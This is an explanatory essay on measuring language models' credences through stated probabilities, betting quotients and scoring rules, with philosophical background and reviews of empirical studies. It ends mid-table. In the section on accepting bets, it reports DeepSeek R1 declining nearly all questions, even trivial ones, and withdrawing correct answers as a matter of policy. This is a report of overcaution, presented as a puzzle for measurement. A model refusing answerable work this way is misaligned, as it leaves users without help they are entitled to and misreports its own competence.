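# Measuring the credences of language models by betting odds and stated probabilities

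## What is a credence, and what would it be to measure one in a language model?

A credence is a degree of belief, or how confident an agent is that something is true, on a scale from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). Philosophers, statisticians and economists have long tried to measure people's credences, chiefly by asking for them and by watching which bets people take. Researchers now apply both procedures to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A researcher can ask a model how likely it is that a certain patient has kidney disease, and the number it writes is its stated probability. Or the researcher can offer it a bet on the diagnosis and infer a number from the odds it accepts. Either procedure, including the exact wording of the prompt, is called an elicitation. Researchers disagree about whether the resulting number measures anything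 in the model.

Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 60% and then turns down a 2:1 bet on it, which would win two points if the event occurs and lose one point if it does not. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ask whether this would show that the model holds no coherent belief at all. For an agent with credence c, the expected gain from the bet is 2c − (1 − c), or 3c − 1, which is positive whenever c is above one third. At a credence of 0.6, the expected gain is 0.8 points, so an agent that cares only about the average number of points should take the bet.

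One could accept 60% as the model's credence and look for a reason why it refused the bet. Smolin and Wilder note that the reason might be risk aversion, but the aversion would have to be strong. With a credence of 0.6, the bet is unattractive only to an agent for whom losing a point is more than three times as bad as gaining a point is good. One could instead infer the credence from the refusal, conclude that it is below one third, and treat the 60% as text that doesn't report it. Or one could doubt that any single number underlies both responses. The choice depends on what a credence is and on how these models produce text.

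### Credence, belief and chance

*Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (Lennertz, 2025) introduces the term "credence" by explaining that to have a credence of 0.5 that it will rain is to be 50% confident that it will rain. Full belief is different because one either has it or lacks it. A person with a credence of 0.6 in rain may pack an umbrella without believing that it will rain.

A credence is also different from a belief about a chance. Lennertz uses the example of Amy, who wonders whether her package has arrived and is 50% confident that it has. The package has already either arrived or not, so the objective chance that it has is now 0 or 1, and Amy knows this. If her credence were a belief that the chance is 50%, she would believe something she knows to be false. Her confidence is also about this one package, not about how often packages arrive.

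The separation is controversial for evidential probability, the degree to which a body of evidence supports a proposition. Lennertz himself defends the view that every credence is fundamentally a thought about evidential probability. The main objection, from the philosopher Jason Konek, modifies Amy's case. A mathematician tells her that the package arrived if and only if a certain mathematical proposition is true. Amy now knows that her evidence settles whether the package arrived, because mathematical propositions are settled by proof, but she cannot tell which way. She believes that the evidential probability is either 0 or 1, yet a middling credence seems reasonable. Lennertz replies that she can still accept a middling evidential probability, meaning that she can use it as a premise for guiding her actions without being committed to its truth. On this account, a credence is no longer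 simply a belief about a probability.

The distinction matters in practice for language models. The question "How likely is it that this patient has kidney disease?" is, on its face, about a probability, and a model could answer it with a figure from a published survey of similar patients. That figure might correctly answer the question as asked and still differ from the model's own confidence, if it has any, about the patient whose record it has just processed.

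### How a language model produces text

A language model computes probabilities that are easy to mistake for credences. It works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, use the example "Who directed Fight Club?" Given this text, the model estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. A program then draws one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, which is called sampling. If it draws "David", it adds that token to the text and runs the model again, and may draw "Fincher" next. A chatbot writes everything this way, including stated probabilities, so it can answer the same question with 60% on one run and 70% on the next.

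The person running the model also controls a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the distribution before a token is drawn. Suppose that at the usual temperature of 1 a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.75 and "No" 0.25, with nothing left for other tokens. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "Yes" rises to 0.90, and at 2 it falls to about 0.63, although the model itself hasn't changed. Keeling and Street therefore object to reading credences directly from the frequency of a model's answers, because a credence should belong to the model, and these frequencies depend partly on a temperature the user chooses. They allow that a temperature of 1, the typical value in training, may be a non-arbitrary choice, but they find no positive reason to think that the frequencies at that temperature reveal credences.

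A credence is a degree of confidence that a proposition is true, while a next-token probability, even an undistorted one, is the probability that a particular token comes next in a text. A good model gives "grandmother" a high probability after the words "In the fairy tale, the wolf ate the", but we wouldn't infer that the model is confident that anyone actually died. Some philosophers have tried to build credences out of next-token probabilities by looking at cases where the next token answers a yes-or-no question. This proposal needs a separate argument, because the fact that both quantities are called probabilities doesn't show that one can be built from the other.

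Whether a language model has credences at all may depend on how it was trained. In pre-training, developers adjust the model's internal parameters, or weights, until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. In post-training, they adjust the weights further, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that this difference matters because a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. Someone who isn't a head chef makes a mistake if they believe they are one, but not if they imagine it. The internal states of a model that has only been pre-trained are defective only if they predict text badly, so the paper concludes that they are not beliefs, even if they represent the world. Post-training that rewards truthful answers can make those states defective when they are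 false, and the model may then have beliefs, and with them credences.

It would be a mistake to rely too heavily on this argument, because human raters reward what they believe is true, which ties the reward to truth less closely than the argument ideally requires. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and leave it open. Their argument is still a reason to ask which kind of model an experimenter used before comparing results.

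A measured credence might belong to a model or to an instance of it, a distinction drawn by Smolin and Wilder. The model is a particular set of weights, and an instance is those weights together with a particular text in the context window. The context window is the text the model uses to compute the next token: the instructions, the conversation so far, and any reasoning it has already written out. Two instances of one model can work through the same case, reach different intermediate conclusions, and then state different probabilities. If the 60% and the refused bet come from separate conversations, they may come from instances that differ in this way, and the apparent conflict would be more like a disagreement between two people than an inconsistency in one.

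### Mentalism and behaviourism

Decision theorists have argued for decades about the nature of the credences they attribute to people. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, set out the two positions. Mentalists hold that credences are real but unobservable states of the agent, like electrons in physics, and that they help cause its behaviour together with its utilities (how much it values the various outcomes). Behaviourists hold that credences and utilities only redescribe the agent's behaviour. On this view, an agent has a credence of 0.6 if that number best represents its choices, and there is no further fact about what its credence is.

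For a behaviourist, measuring credences means fitting numbers to choices. A representation theorem gives conditions that behaviour meets if and only if some probabilities, some utilities, or both together can account for it. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes applying such theorems to language models. An experimenter would generate a batch of choice problems, collect the model's responses, and check whether they meet the conditions, without needing to know any correct answers. The simplest of the theorems, from the statistician Bruno de Finetti, treats stated probabilities as prices for bets. Some probability measure fits them if and only if no combination of bets at those prices guarantees the model a loss.

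This is rigorous, but a finite set of choices can often be represented in more than one way, as Andrews points out for utilities. The same problem arises for credences. A credence of 0.3 with indifference to risk would explain the refused bet, but so would a credence of 0.6 with a strong dislike of losses. More bets can narrow the possibilities if the responses come from one agent, so Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role throughout each batch. If no combination of credence and utility fits the whole batch, the behaviourist must conclude that the model has no credences about these events or has them only approximately.

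The mentalist can use the same bets, but as evidence of a credence. Dietrich and List compare this to archaeology, which uses pots and pans to learn how people lived. Verbal reports and findings about what goes on inside the agent also count as evidence. But the mentalist needs a reason to think that the evidence depends on the credence. A stated 60% measures a credence of 0.6 only if some state of the model corresponds to that degree of confidence, helps to produce the number, and would have produced a different number had the confidence been different. That state should also affect what the model does. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests for such a link by asking a model for a probability in one context and an action in another, and checking whether the action provides information about the true outcome that the stated probability does not.

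Keeling and Street argue that when researchers write that a model is 75% confident, they generally mean it in the mentalist's sense. Researchers usually rely on what models report about their own confidence, or on how often they repeat an answer, whereas a behaviourist would look for consistent choices. Researchers also want models to be honest about their internal states, which makes little sense if models have no such states. Keeling and Street find it plausible that language models have credences in this sense, but in 2024 they judged the evidence inconclusive.

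Smolin and Wilder take a more modest approach that either camp can use. They treat belief as a single hidden number, inferred from some of a model's answers and choices, and test how well it predicts the others. Success would show that talk of belief is useful for predicting the model. They acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every such prediction and still deny that the model believes anything. That seems right, although if the number predicted a model's choices across many unfamiliar situations, the sceptic would need to explain why it worked so well.

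### Calibration

Much of the research on stated probabilities concerns a different question, namely whether the numbers agree with the facts. A forecaster is calibrated if, of the claims to which it gives 80%, 80% turn out true, and likewise for every other percentage. Calibration alone is a weak requirement, so researchers often add the Brier score, which is the squared distance between each stated probability and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). Hofweber and colleagues sum these squares; dividing the sum by the number of claims gives the common averaged version, in which 0 is perfect and lower is better. Suppose that six of ten claims are true:

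- Forecaster A gives all ten claims 60%: (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24.
- Forecaster B gives 80% to five claims, four of them true, and 40% to the other five, two of them true: (4 × 0.2² + 1 × 0.8² + 2 × 0.6² + 3 × 0.4²) / 10 = 0.20.

Both are perfectly calibrated, but B scores better because it partly distinguishes the true claims from the false ones, and A does not distinguish them at all.

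Neither measure establishes that a number expresses a credence. Forecaster A could be a sheet of paper with "60%" printed on it. Less trivially, a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person, as the AI researcher Stephanie Lin and her colleagues note in a passage Keeling and Street quote. For example, a model might learn to reproduce the forecasts of a good weather service. When the service would announce a 70% chance of rain, the model writes 70%, and it rains on 70% of those days. The model's forecasts are calibrated and useful, but the calibration comes from the service, and the model would write the same number whatever its own confidence was. Conversely, an overconfident person who sincerely reports their credences will be badly calibrated, but the reports will still be accurate measurements of those credences.

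### What an elicited number could reflect

If the 60% in the opening case reflects a credence, the model should give roughly the same number when the experimenter rephrases the question, and its willingness to bet should rise and fall with that number. This should hold even if aversion to losses or a misreading of the odds shifts the point at which the model starts to bet, so one refusal to bet would be only weak evidence against the credence.

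The number might instead reflect something the model accepts for the task at hand. A prompt that casts the model as a medical forecaster may lead it to adopt a textbook rate as a working premise, and a prompt about gambling may lead it to work from more cautious premises. The number could then be quite stable within each task but differ between them.

Or the number might mostly reflect the wording of the question. Keeling and Street point out that models assign different probabilities to their answers when asked "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", although the two questions mean the same thing. Smolin and Wilder also found that weaker models often act only at a higher probability when the prompt describes the action as a bet, though this effect was largely absent in the strongest models they tested. What the number reflects may therefore differ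 between models, and all of these influences may affect a single number at once.

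## How are betting odds supposed to reveal a credence?

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti independently worked out the betting method in the 1920s. Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician at Cambridge, wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926, and it appeared in 1931, after his death. De Finetti had a complete version by 1928 and gave the classic statement of it in 1937. On their theory, reasonable people with the same evidence can have different credences, so a probability always belongs to a particular person and has to be found out from that person.

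Gillies, in *The subjective theory*, recounts two other ways of measuring degrees of belief that Ramsey considered. One was a "psychogalvanometer" that would register a person's degree of belief directly, but no such instrument existed. The other was to ask people how strongly they feel that something is true. Ramsey rejected this because the beliefs we hold most firmly often come with almost no feeling. Gillies gives the example of cutting a slice of bread. He is very confident that it will nourish him and eats it without hesitation, but he feels nothing in particular about it. Ramsey concluded that the degree of a belief is roughly the extent to which we are prepared to act on it. Betting is a convenient action for measuring this because an experimenter can vary its terms. Ramsey also thought it representative of action in general, since someone who goes to the station is in effect betting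 that the train will run.

De Finetti had a more radical reason for using bets. Suppes, in *Some philosophical reflections on de Finetti's thought*, quotes him as saying that a notion is a word without meaning until we know how to verify statements about it in practice. This puts him close to the behaviourists, whereas Ramsey in 1926 was closer to the mentalists and used the bet as a measuring instrument. Ramsey later dropped this psychological reading, and his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* instead treats subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

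### From odds to a betting quotient

Gillies describes the procedure as an experiment in which a psychologist, Ms A, wants to know how strongly Mr B believes that some event will occur. Mr B names a number q, and Ms A then chooses a stake S. He pays her q × S, and she pays him S if the event occurs. His betting quotient is q, the price of the bet divided by its prize.

Why should q match his credence? Suppose that Mr B values money linearly, meaning that each extra pound is worth as much to him as the last. His credence in p is c, and he can pay q for a prize of 1 if p is true. He then gains 1 − q if p is true and loses q if it is false:

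expected gain = c(1 − q) − (1 − c)q = c − q

A bettor expects to gain if the price per unit of prize, q, is below his credence, c, and to lose if it is above. He is indifferent only when q = c. For a prize of S the expected gain is (c − q)S, so the price per unit at which he is indifferent doesn't depend on the size of the prize.

Odds are another way to express the quotient. Someone who bets at odds of a:b gains a if the bet succeeds and loses b if it fails. A winner also gets the stake b back, so the bettor in effect pays b for a prize of a + b, and the quotient is b/(a + b). Odds of 4:1 correspond to a quotient of 0.2, even odds to 0.5, and odds of 1:4 to 0.8. The 2:1 bet that the model refused in the opening case has a quotient of one third.

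A single response to a bet gives only a bound on the agent's credence. If an agent with linear utility accepts a bet at 2:1, its credence is at least one third, and if it then refuses even odds, its credence is at most one half. The experimenter has to vary the odds until the agent switches between accepting and refusing to find its betting quotient.

Gillies's procedure tries to find the credence in one step by asking Mr B outright for his price, q, which gives him an opportunity to bargain. He would want a low price if he were buying the bet and a high one if he were selling it. Ms A can therefore also choose a negative stake, which makes Mr B the seller, who receives the price and pays out the prize if the event occurs. Gillies says that Mr B must not know which side he will be on when he names q, and that this forces him to reveal his actual credence.

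This argument is incomplete, because uncertainty about which side of the bet he will have to take does not by itself give a bettor an incentive to name his credence. Suppose that Mr B's credence is 0.6 but he names a price of 0.5. He expects to gain 0.1 per unit if he has to buy and to lose 0.1 if he has to sell. If he thinks these equally likely, he expects to break even, as he would at any other price. But 0.6 is the only price at which he does not expect to lose on either side, so a cautious bettor would choose it.

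### Why a price can differ from a credence

The derivation assumed that utility is linear in money, but people don't usually value large sums that way. Consider an agent with wealth of 100 whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth, so that going from 50 to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 200. It has coherent credences of 0.6 in p and 0.4 in not-p. How much would it pay for a bet that pays 100 if p is true?

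At a price of x, it ends up with 200 − x if p is true and 100 − x if p is false. It is indifferent when the expected utility of betting equals the utility of keeping its 100:

0.6 ln(200 − x) + 0.4 ln(100 − x) = ln(100)

The solution is about 47, a quotient of 0.47. For the same bet on not-p, we swap the weights 0.6 and 0.4 and get a price of about 30, a quotient of 0.30. An experimenter who took these quotients as credences would get both wrong. Because the quotients add up to only 0.77, the experimenter might also conclude that the agent is incoherent, although its credences are coherent.

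The logarithmic agent would demand about 70 to sell the bet on p, which means receiving the price and paying out 100 if p is true. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting interpretation and the problem of interference*, define a bet as fair for an agent if the agent is willing both to buy it and to sell it. A betting quotient in this sense exists only if some bet on the proposition is fair and all fair bets on it have the same ratio of price to prize. At this stake, no bet on p is fair for the logarithmic agent, because it buys only at 47 or less and sells only at 70 or more.

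A different problem arises when the truth of p affects how much the prize is worth to the agent. Suppose that the logarithmic agent's wealth of 100 includes a house worth 80, and that its credence that the house will burn down is 0.01. It would pay up to about 1.60 for insurance that pays 80 after a fire. Buying the insurance at that price amounts to betting on the fire with a quotient of 0.02, twice the agent's credence. The quotient is higher because an extra pound is worth five times as much to the agent when it has 20 left as when it has 100.

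A bet can reveal an agent's credence in p even if she cares whether p is true. Suppose a supporter would be equally delighted by her team's victory whether or not she had bet on it. Her delight then adds the same amount to the value of betting and of not betting, so it doesn't affect her choice. The bet misleads us only if the result changes how much she values the winnings, for instance because money won on a rival's victory would give her no pleasure.

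The offer of a bet may also change the credence it is meant to measure. If a stranger offers generous odds that a card is red, I may suspect that the stranger has seen the card. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, call this kind of problem interference. Whether an agent accepts a bet depends on its credence when it faces the offer, not its credence beforehand. Sometimes the bet even affects whether the proposition is true. Someone may be 95% confident that she will place no bets today, but she would be foolish to pay anything for a bet on it, because buying the bet would make her lose. The paper traces such cases to a gap between the credence that a proposition is true and the credence that it would be true if one bet on it.

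Finally, an agent may dislike betting or have no interest in winning. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), imagine a Zen monk who has credences about the mountains in front of him but no preferences. He is indifferent to every bet at every price, so his betting behaviour doesn't reveal his credences. Eriksson and Hájek reject attempts to reduce credences to betting behaviour, to measure them by it, or to analyse them through preferences more generally. They conclude that we should take "degree of belief" as a primitive concept.

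The monk is a serious problem for anyone who, like de Finetti, uses bets to explain what a credence is, but less of a problem for someone who only wants to measure credences. Betting may still work as a measure for agents who, unlike the monk, care about winning. But we then need a reason to think that the agent we are measuring is one of them.

### Smaller stakes and known chances

De Finetti's early remedy for non-linear utility was to keep the stakes small, because a curved utility function is almost straight over a small range. If we reduce the logarithmic agent's prize from 100 to 10, its quotients for p and not-p rise to about 0.588 and 0.388. With a prize of 1 they are 0.599 and 0.399, which is close enough to 0.6 and 0.4 for most purposes.

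Ramsey objected that small bets introduce a "reluctance to bother about trifles". Gillies replies that the experimenter can look for a stake small enough to be harmless but large enough to make the bettor think, especially if the bettor is willing to cooperate. He cites de Finetti, who had his students give betting quotients for Italian football matches and invited the porter to join in. The porter, who knew more about football than the students, nearly always did best.

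However, small stakes do not make the homeowner's betting quotient match its credence. As the insurance payout shrinks towards zero, the quotient for a fire rises towards 0.048, almost five times the credence, because even a tiny payout would arrive after a fire, when money is most valuable to the homeowner.

Ramsey's own solution was to measure utilities first. He starts with a proposition that is ethically neutral, meaning that the agent doesn't care about its truth for its own sake, and in which the agent's credence is one half. We can recognise such a credence without knowing any utilities. If the agent prefers outcome A to outcome B, but doesn't mind whether it gets A if the proposition is true and B if it is false or the other way round, then it must consider truth and falsity equally likely. Gambles on this proposition then show which differences between outcomes are equally large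 for the agent, and these comparisons yield a scale of utility. Once we have the scale, we look for a sure outcome that the agent values exactly as much as a gamble on p:

credence in p = (utility of the sure outcome − utility if p is false) / (utility if p is true − utility if p is false)

In the logarithmic case, the sure outcome is a wealth of 100, and the agent that pays 47.1 ends up with 152.9 or 52.9. The formula gives (ln 100 − ln 52.9) / (ln 152.9 − ln 52.9), which is 0.60. So if we know the utility function, we can recover the correct credence from a price that looked like a credence of 0.47.

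Gillies considers measuring utility satisfactorily "a virtually impossible task". He doubts, for example, that we can compare the pleasure of an hour's swimming with that of an hour's reading, and he prefers small bets in money. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* at least reduces what Ramsey's method requires, by offering a representation theorem for a version without ethically neutral propositions.

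We can avoid measuring utility altogether by comparing a bet with a lottery whose chances are known. The agent chooses between a prize of 100 if p is true and the same prize if a ball drawn from an urn is black. The experimenter varies the share of black balls until the agent is indifferent. If that share is r, then:

c × u(win) + (1 − c) × u(no win) = r × u(win) + (1 − r) × u(no win)

As long as the agent prefers winning to not winning, this holds only when c = r. The two utilities cancel, so risk aversion doesn't affect the result. The logarithmic agent is indifferent at 60 black balls in 100, even with the large prize. But the prize must be worth the same however the agent wins it. This isn't true for the homeowner, so the comparison also gives 0.048 in that case when the prize is tiny.

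### Scoring rules

A scoring rule gives the agent a reward or penalty that depends on its stated probability and on what happens. The rule is proper if an agent that wants the best expected score can do no better than report its credence, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The squared error behind the Brier score has this stronger property. For an agent with a credence of c that reports r, the expected penalty is:

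c(1 − r)² + (1 − c)r² = (r − c)² + c(1 − c)

Only the term (r − c)² depends on the report, and it is smallest when r = c. An agent with a credence of 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 if it reports 0.6, 0.25 if it reports 0.5 and 0.28 if it reports 0.8. Without the squares, the penalty would be the distance from the truth, 1 − r or r, and the same agent would expect a penalty of 0.6 − 0.2r. It would then do best to report 1, even though it isn't certain.

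A strictly proper rule also supplies the incentive that Gillies's procedure lacked. Suppose Mr B names a number q, and the experimenter then draws a price at random between 0 and 1. If the price is below q, Mr B buys a bet with a prize of 1 at that price. Otherwise there is no bet. If he names a number above his credence c, he may have to buy at a price he considers too high. If he names a number below it, he may miss a bet he considers cheap. His expected gain is cq − q²/2, which is greatest at q = c, and any other q lowers it by (q − c)²/2. This is the quadratic rule again, up to a change of scale.

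The incentive to report the exact credence is weak, since reporting 0.5 when the credence is 0.6 raises the expected penalty by only 0.01. It also works only if the agent values the score linearly, because it applies to the expected score. If the logarithmic agent received a payment of 100 minus 100 times the penalty, it would do best to report about 0.58, because a report closer to 0.5 reduces the penalty in the worst outcome.

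The experimenter can remove this distortion by paying in lottery tickets for a single fixed prize instead of in money. The agent's score is then its chance of winning, which is 1 − (1 − r)² if p is true and 1 − r² if p is false. An agent with a credence of 0.6 has an overall chance of 0.76 if it reports 0.6, compared with 0.75 if it reports 0.5 and 0.72 if it reports 0.8. The only outcomes are winning and not winning, so an agent that prefers to win wants the highest chance of winning, whatever the shape of its utility function. As with the urn, the prize must still be worth the same to the agent whether or not p is true.

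### Bets that exist only in a prompt

Studies of people can usually assume that their subjects would rather have more money. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* that scoring rules for people rely on assumptions of this kind, and that a specific utility function is hard to justify for language models. It is also hard to give a model a credible incentive. A prompt may offer a hundred pounds or ten points, but the model has no use for either, and typically nobody pays it after the conversation. For all we know, the model, like the monk, doesn't care whether it wins the bet.

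Most of the justification for using small stakes does not apply to language models. A small bet limits the effect of a person's risk aversion because it is small relative to the person's wealth, and a model has no wealth except what the prompt describes. A model might still choose as a risk-averse person would, perhaps because it learned from text written by such people, but then we have no reason to expect it to stop doing so when the stake in the prompt is 1 point instead of 100 points.

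An experimenter could instead write the utility function into the prompt by telling the model to maximise its expected number of points. If the model follows the instruction, its switching point shows which probability it used in the calculation. That probability could be its credence or a premise it adopted for the exercise.

Scoring rules in a prompt face the same difficulty. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a satirical dialogue by Jessica on a statistics blog, a speaker doubts that a model would react to such a rule, since models "don't experience rewards like a person". The speaker also points out that developers train models with scoring rules. Pre-training usually does this with cross-entropy loss, which penalises the model according to the probability it gave the actual next token. That rule applies to next-token probabilities and changes the weights. A rule described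 in a prompt does neither, and is only more text for the model to process.

I think the lottery comparison is the only one of these repairs that works, because it assumes so little about the model's utility.

The model must choose as though winning were better than not winning, treat the prize as equally good either way, and take the stated chances at face value. An experimenter can partly check this by offering a choice between a 90% chance and a 10% chance of the prize. If the model doesn't reliably choose the 90% chance, we can't infer its credence from its choices between the urn and p. If it does, the share of black balls at which it switches may be its credence. Lottery tickets require the same assumptions, but the model must also know or work out which report gives it the best chance of winning.

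None of these methods deals with interference, in which the measurement itself changes the model's credence or its choice. Yamin and colleagues ask for probabilities and actions in separate context windows, so that a number the model has already written cannot influence its choice. In studies of people, stating a belief can affect what they do later. But the text of the offer may still shift the model's credence about the case, so the experimenter may measure a different credence from the one an instance would have if it were only asked a question.

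### Staying neutral about utility

Yamin and colleagues respond to the problem of unknown utility by not assuming any particular utility function. They ask whether a model's stated probabilities could be the credences of any rational agent that acts as the model does. Suppose that a model can either treat a patient or wait. Let A be the advantage of treating over waiting if the patient has the disease, and B the advantage if the patient does not. For an agent with credence c, the expected advantage of treating is:

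cA + (1 − c)B

We don't know A or B, but the expression is a straight line in c, so as the credence rises, the case for treating must steadily strengthen, steadily weaken, or stay the same. Suppose that a model often treats when it states 20%, rarely when it states 50%, and often when it states 80%. No fixed values of A and B would produce this pattern if the stated probabilities were its credences. Yamin and colleagues allow for random variation in the choices and for agents that distort probabilities in a consistent direction, as people averse to risk may do, so neither would explain this pattern.

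This avoids the mistake in the logarithmic example, where the experimenter attributed an effect of the agent's utility to its credences. It is also a weaker measurement, because a model can pass without having the credences it states. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that both reported and acted at random could satisfy one of their conditions.

Suppose a model always understates its confidence, writing 60% when its credence is 0.8 and 40% when it is 0.5, but still gives higher numbers to the claims it is more confident in. Its choices would still move in one direction as the stated number rose, so this test could not detect the understatement. An experimenter who stays neutral about the model's utility can therefore reject some stated probabilities as credences, but needs a further assumption to establish that 60% means 0.6 and not 0.8. The lottery comparison, for example, assumes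 that the model prefers to win.

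## What do language models do when they are offered bets?

Researchers have offered bets to language models in three main ways. Some ask the model to name fair odds, which would give its betting quotient directly if it understands the request. Others set the terms and let the model accept or refuse, so it doesn't have to produce a number, but each response only puts a bound on its credence. A third group fixes the odds and lets the model choose how much to stake. The stakes may show which claims the model is more confident in, but an experimenter can't convert them into credences without knowing how the model weighs risk against gain.

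### Asking for fair odds

Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, asked 2024 versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2 187 yes-or-no questions about causation. One question was whether a nurse's carelessness caused the premature death of a patient who already had terminal cancer. The models answered about 70% of the questions correctly. Each model also had to give fair odds that its answer was correct. According to the prompt, a person could either bet a dollar at those odds or force the model to bet a dollar against them. The model therefore had to set the odds without being told which side of the bet it would take, like Mr B in Gillies's procedure.

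GPT-4o gave odds of 1:1 for 55% of its answers and higher or lower odds for the rest. With a shorter prompt that only asked for fair odds, the share of 1:1 odds rose to 81%. Taken literally, odds of 1:1 imply a credence of 50% that the answer is right. Yet when Pawitan and Holmes asked the model to reconsider, it kept 96% of its answers.

Pawitan and Holmes suspect that GPT-4o misunderstood betting odds, perhaps because the models had been told to be brief. The other two models' answers also suggest some confusion about the word "odds". GPT-4 Turbo gave odds of 1:1 for 22% of its answers and below 1 for the rest, while Mistral gave odds above 1 for nearly all of its answers. On a yes-or-no question, a model that thinks its answer is probably wrong should give the other answer, so GPT-4 Turbo's low odds are more likely to reflect a different convention than low confidence. Someone who is 80%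 confident can write 4:1, putting the chances in favour first, or 1:4, putting the possible winnings first. To make the models comparable, Pawitan and Holmes inverted all odds below 1.

This can't explain GPT-4o's even odds, because 1:1 means the same in both conventions. GPT-4o may instead have misread "fair odds" as even odds, just as a fair coin is one with even chances. The increase to 81% fits this explanation, since the shorter prompt gave the model less information.

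GPT-4o's credence in those answers could have been one half even though it kept them, because an agent that thinks two answers equally likely has no reason to switch. Keeping an answer is also a poor measure of confidence. Mistral kept only 13% of its answers when told "Please think again carefully", but 98% when the request followed a question about its confidence and described double-checking as routine. GPT-4o's confidence scores are a better reason to doubt that its credence was one half. Asked for a score from 0 to 100, it gave 95 or more to 40% of its answers, which would correspond to odds of at least 19:1. But it gave odds above 2:1 to only 17%, so the scores and the odds can't both be its betting quotients.

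This doesn't show that GPT-4o had no credences. It was the only one of the three models whose odds were significantly associated with accuracy and with its confidence scores, so its odds seem to have carried some information even though many were 1:1. An experimenter could distinguish between the two explanations by asking for fair odds on events with known chances. A model that offers 1:1 on a die landing on six has not understood the question. If it gives the right odds for the die but still offers 1:1 on most of its own answers, misunderstanding is a much less plausible explanation.

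### Accepting or refusing a bet

In an early study, *Can Language Representation Models Think in Bets?*, Tang and Kejriwal (2022) gave language models bets with known chances, on events such as a coin toss or the colour of a card. They tested BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BigBird, which are older models that choose among listed answers and don't write replies. The models had to pick the option with the best expected gain, and could do this only after further training on bets with the same structure. When Tang and Kejriwal changed the structure, performance fell by more than 25% on average but stayed well above chance. The experiment tests whether a model can use a probability to choose the better bet, which the betting method assumes. It doesn't measure credences, because the chances were known.

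Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, offered bets to 20 newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. After most of its answers, a model had to say whether it would keep or withdraw the answer, and whether it would bet that the answer was correct. On six questions designed to mislead, 17 models got all six wrong, but kept and bet on every answer.

The bets can't support the claim about maximum confidence, because they had no stated odds. The sample questions offer two options, so an agent that picks the likelier one is at least 50% confident in it. If the odds were assumed to be even, an agent that was only 51% confident in every answer should have accepted every bet. The 17 models were wrong, and apparently didn't expect to be, but we can't tell from the bets how confident they were.

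One of Cacioli's tasks comes closer to a bet at stated odds. Before each of 72 questions, the model chose whether to answer directly, ask for a hint, or decline. A direct answer earned full credit if correct and nothing if wrong, a correct answer after a hint earned half credit, and declining earned a quarter. Answering directly therefore means giving up a guaranteed 0.25 for a chance of winning 1, which is a bet with a quotient of 0.25. An agent that wants the highest expected credit should decline only if its credence that it would answer correctly is below one quarter.

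DeepSeek R1 declined 98.6% of these questions, although the sample question asks for the chemical formula of water. If it was choosing by the payoffs, its credence that it could answer was below 25% almost every time. This is hard to believe, because R1 also withdrew nearly all its answers on four of Cacioli's other tasks, where its accuracy was near-perfect. Cacioli's explanation is that R1's written reasoning raises enough doubts to make it withdraw as a matter of policy. That seems more plausible, and if it is right, we can learn very little from the refusals about R1's credence on any particular question.

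Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did the opposite and answered 98.6% of the questions directly. Cacioli counts this as a failure to adjust to difficulty, but it could equally be the right policy. A model that took a hint could earn at most half the credit, so answering directly was best whenever it was more than 50% confident. The two models averaged 0.91 and 0.84 of the available credit. An offer at one price can separate high credences from low ones only if the agent has credences on both sides of that price, and most of these models' credences may have been well above it.

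### Choosing a stake

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) let models choose the size of their bets. Six models first answered 100 questions in mathematics and logic. Three others, Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking, then predicted which of these answers were correct, using the question and a short description of each anonymous model. They worked in four rounds of 25 questions and learned the results after each round. In the control condition they only made predictions, while in the other they also started with 1,000,000 units of an invented currency, LLMCoin, and staked between 1 and 100,000 at even odds. Each predictor went through each condition three times, giving 5,400 predictions per condition.

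Accuracy was 81.5% with betting and 79.1% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. But predictions with larger stakes were correct much more often. Of the 170 largest bets, 168 (about 99%) were correct, compared with 74% of the smallest.

It is tempting to interpret a large stake as a high betting quotient, but the betting quotient is a price, and here the price never changed. At even odds, taking a bet shows only that the agent's credence is at least one half. How much it should stake depends on its utility. Suppose that an agent has credence p in its prediction and wants to maximise the expected logarithm of its wealth. If it stakes a fraction f of its wealth at even odds, it has to maximise:

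p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

Setting the derivative to zero gives p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), so f = 2p − 1. This is the even-odds case of the Kelly criterion, a staking rule that maximises the long-run growth rate of wealth. An agent with a credence of 0.6 stakes 20% of its wealth, and one with a credence of 0.9 stakes 80%.

Todasco's limit of 100,000 was 10% of the starting bankroll, and 2p − 1 is 10% when p is 0.55. For every credence above 0.55, this agent would want to stake more than the limit allowed. It would bet 100,000 whether its credence was 0.56 or 0.99. Applying the formula in reverse to the actual stakes gives absurd results:

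| Stake | Bets | Correct | Credence implied by the formula at a bankroll of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% | 0.500 to 0.5005 |
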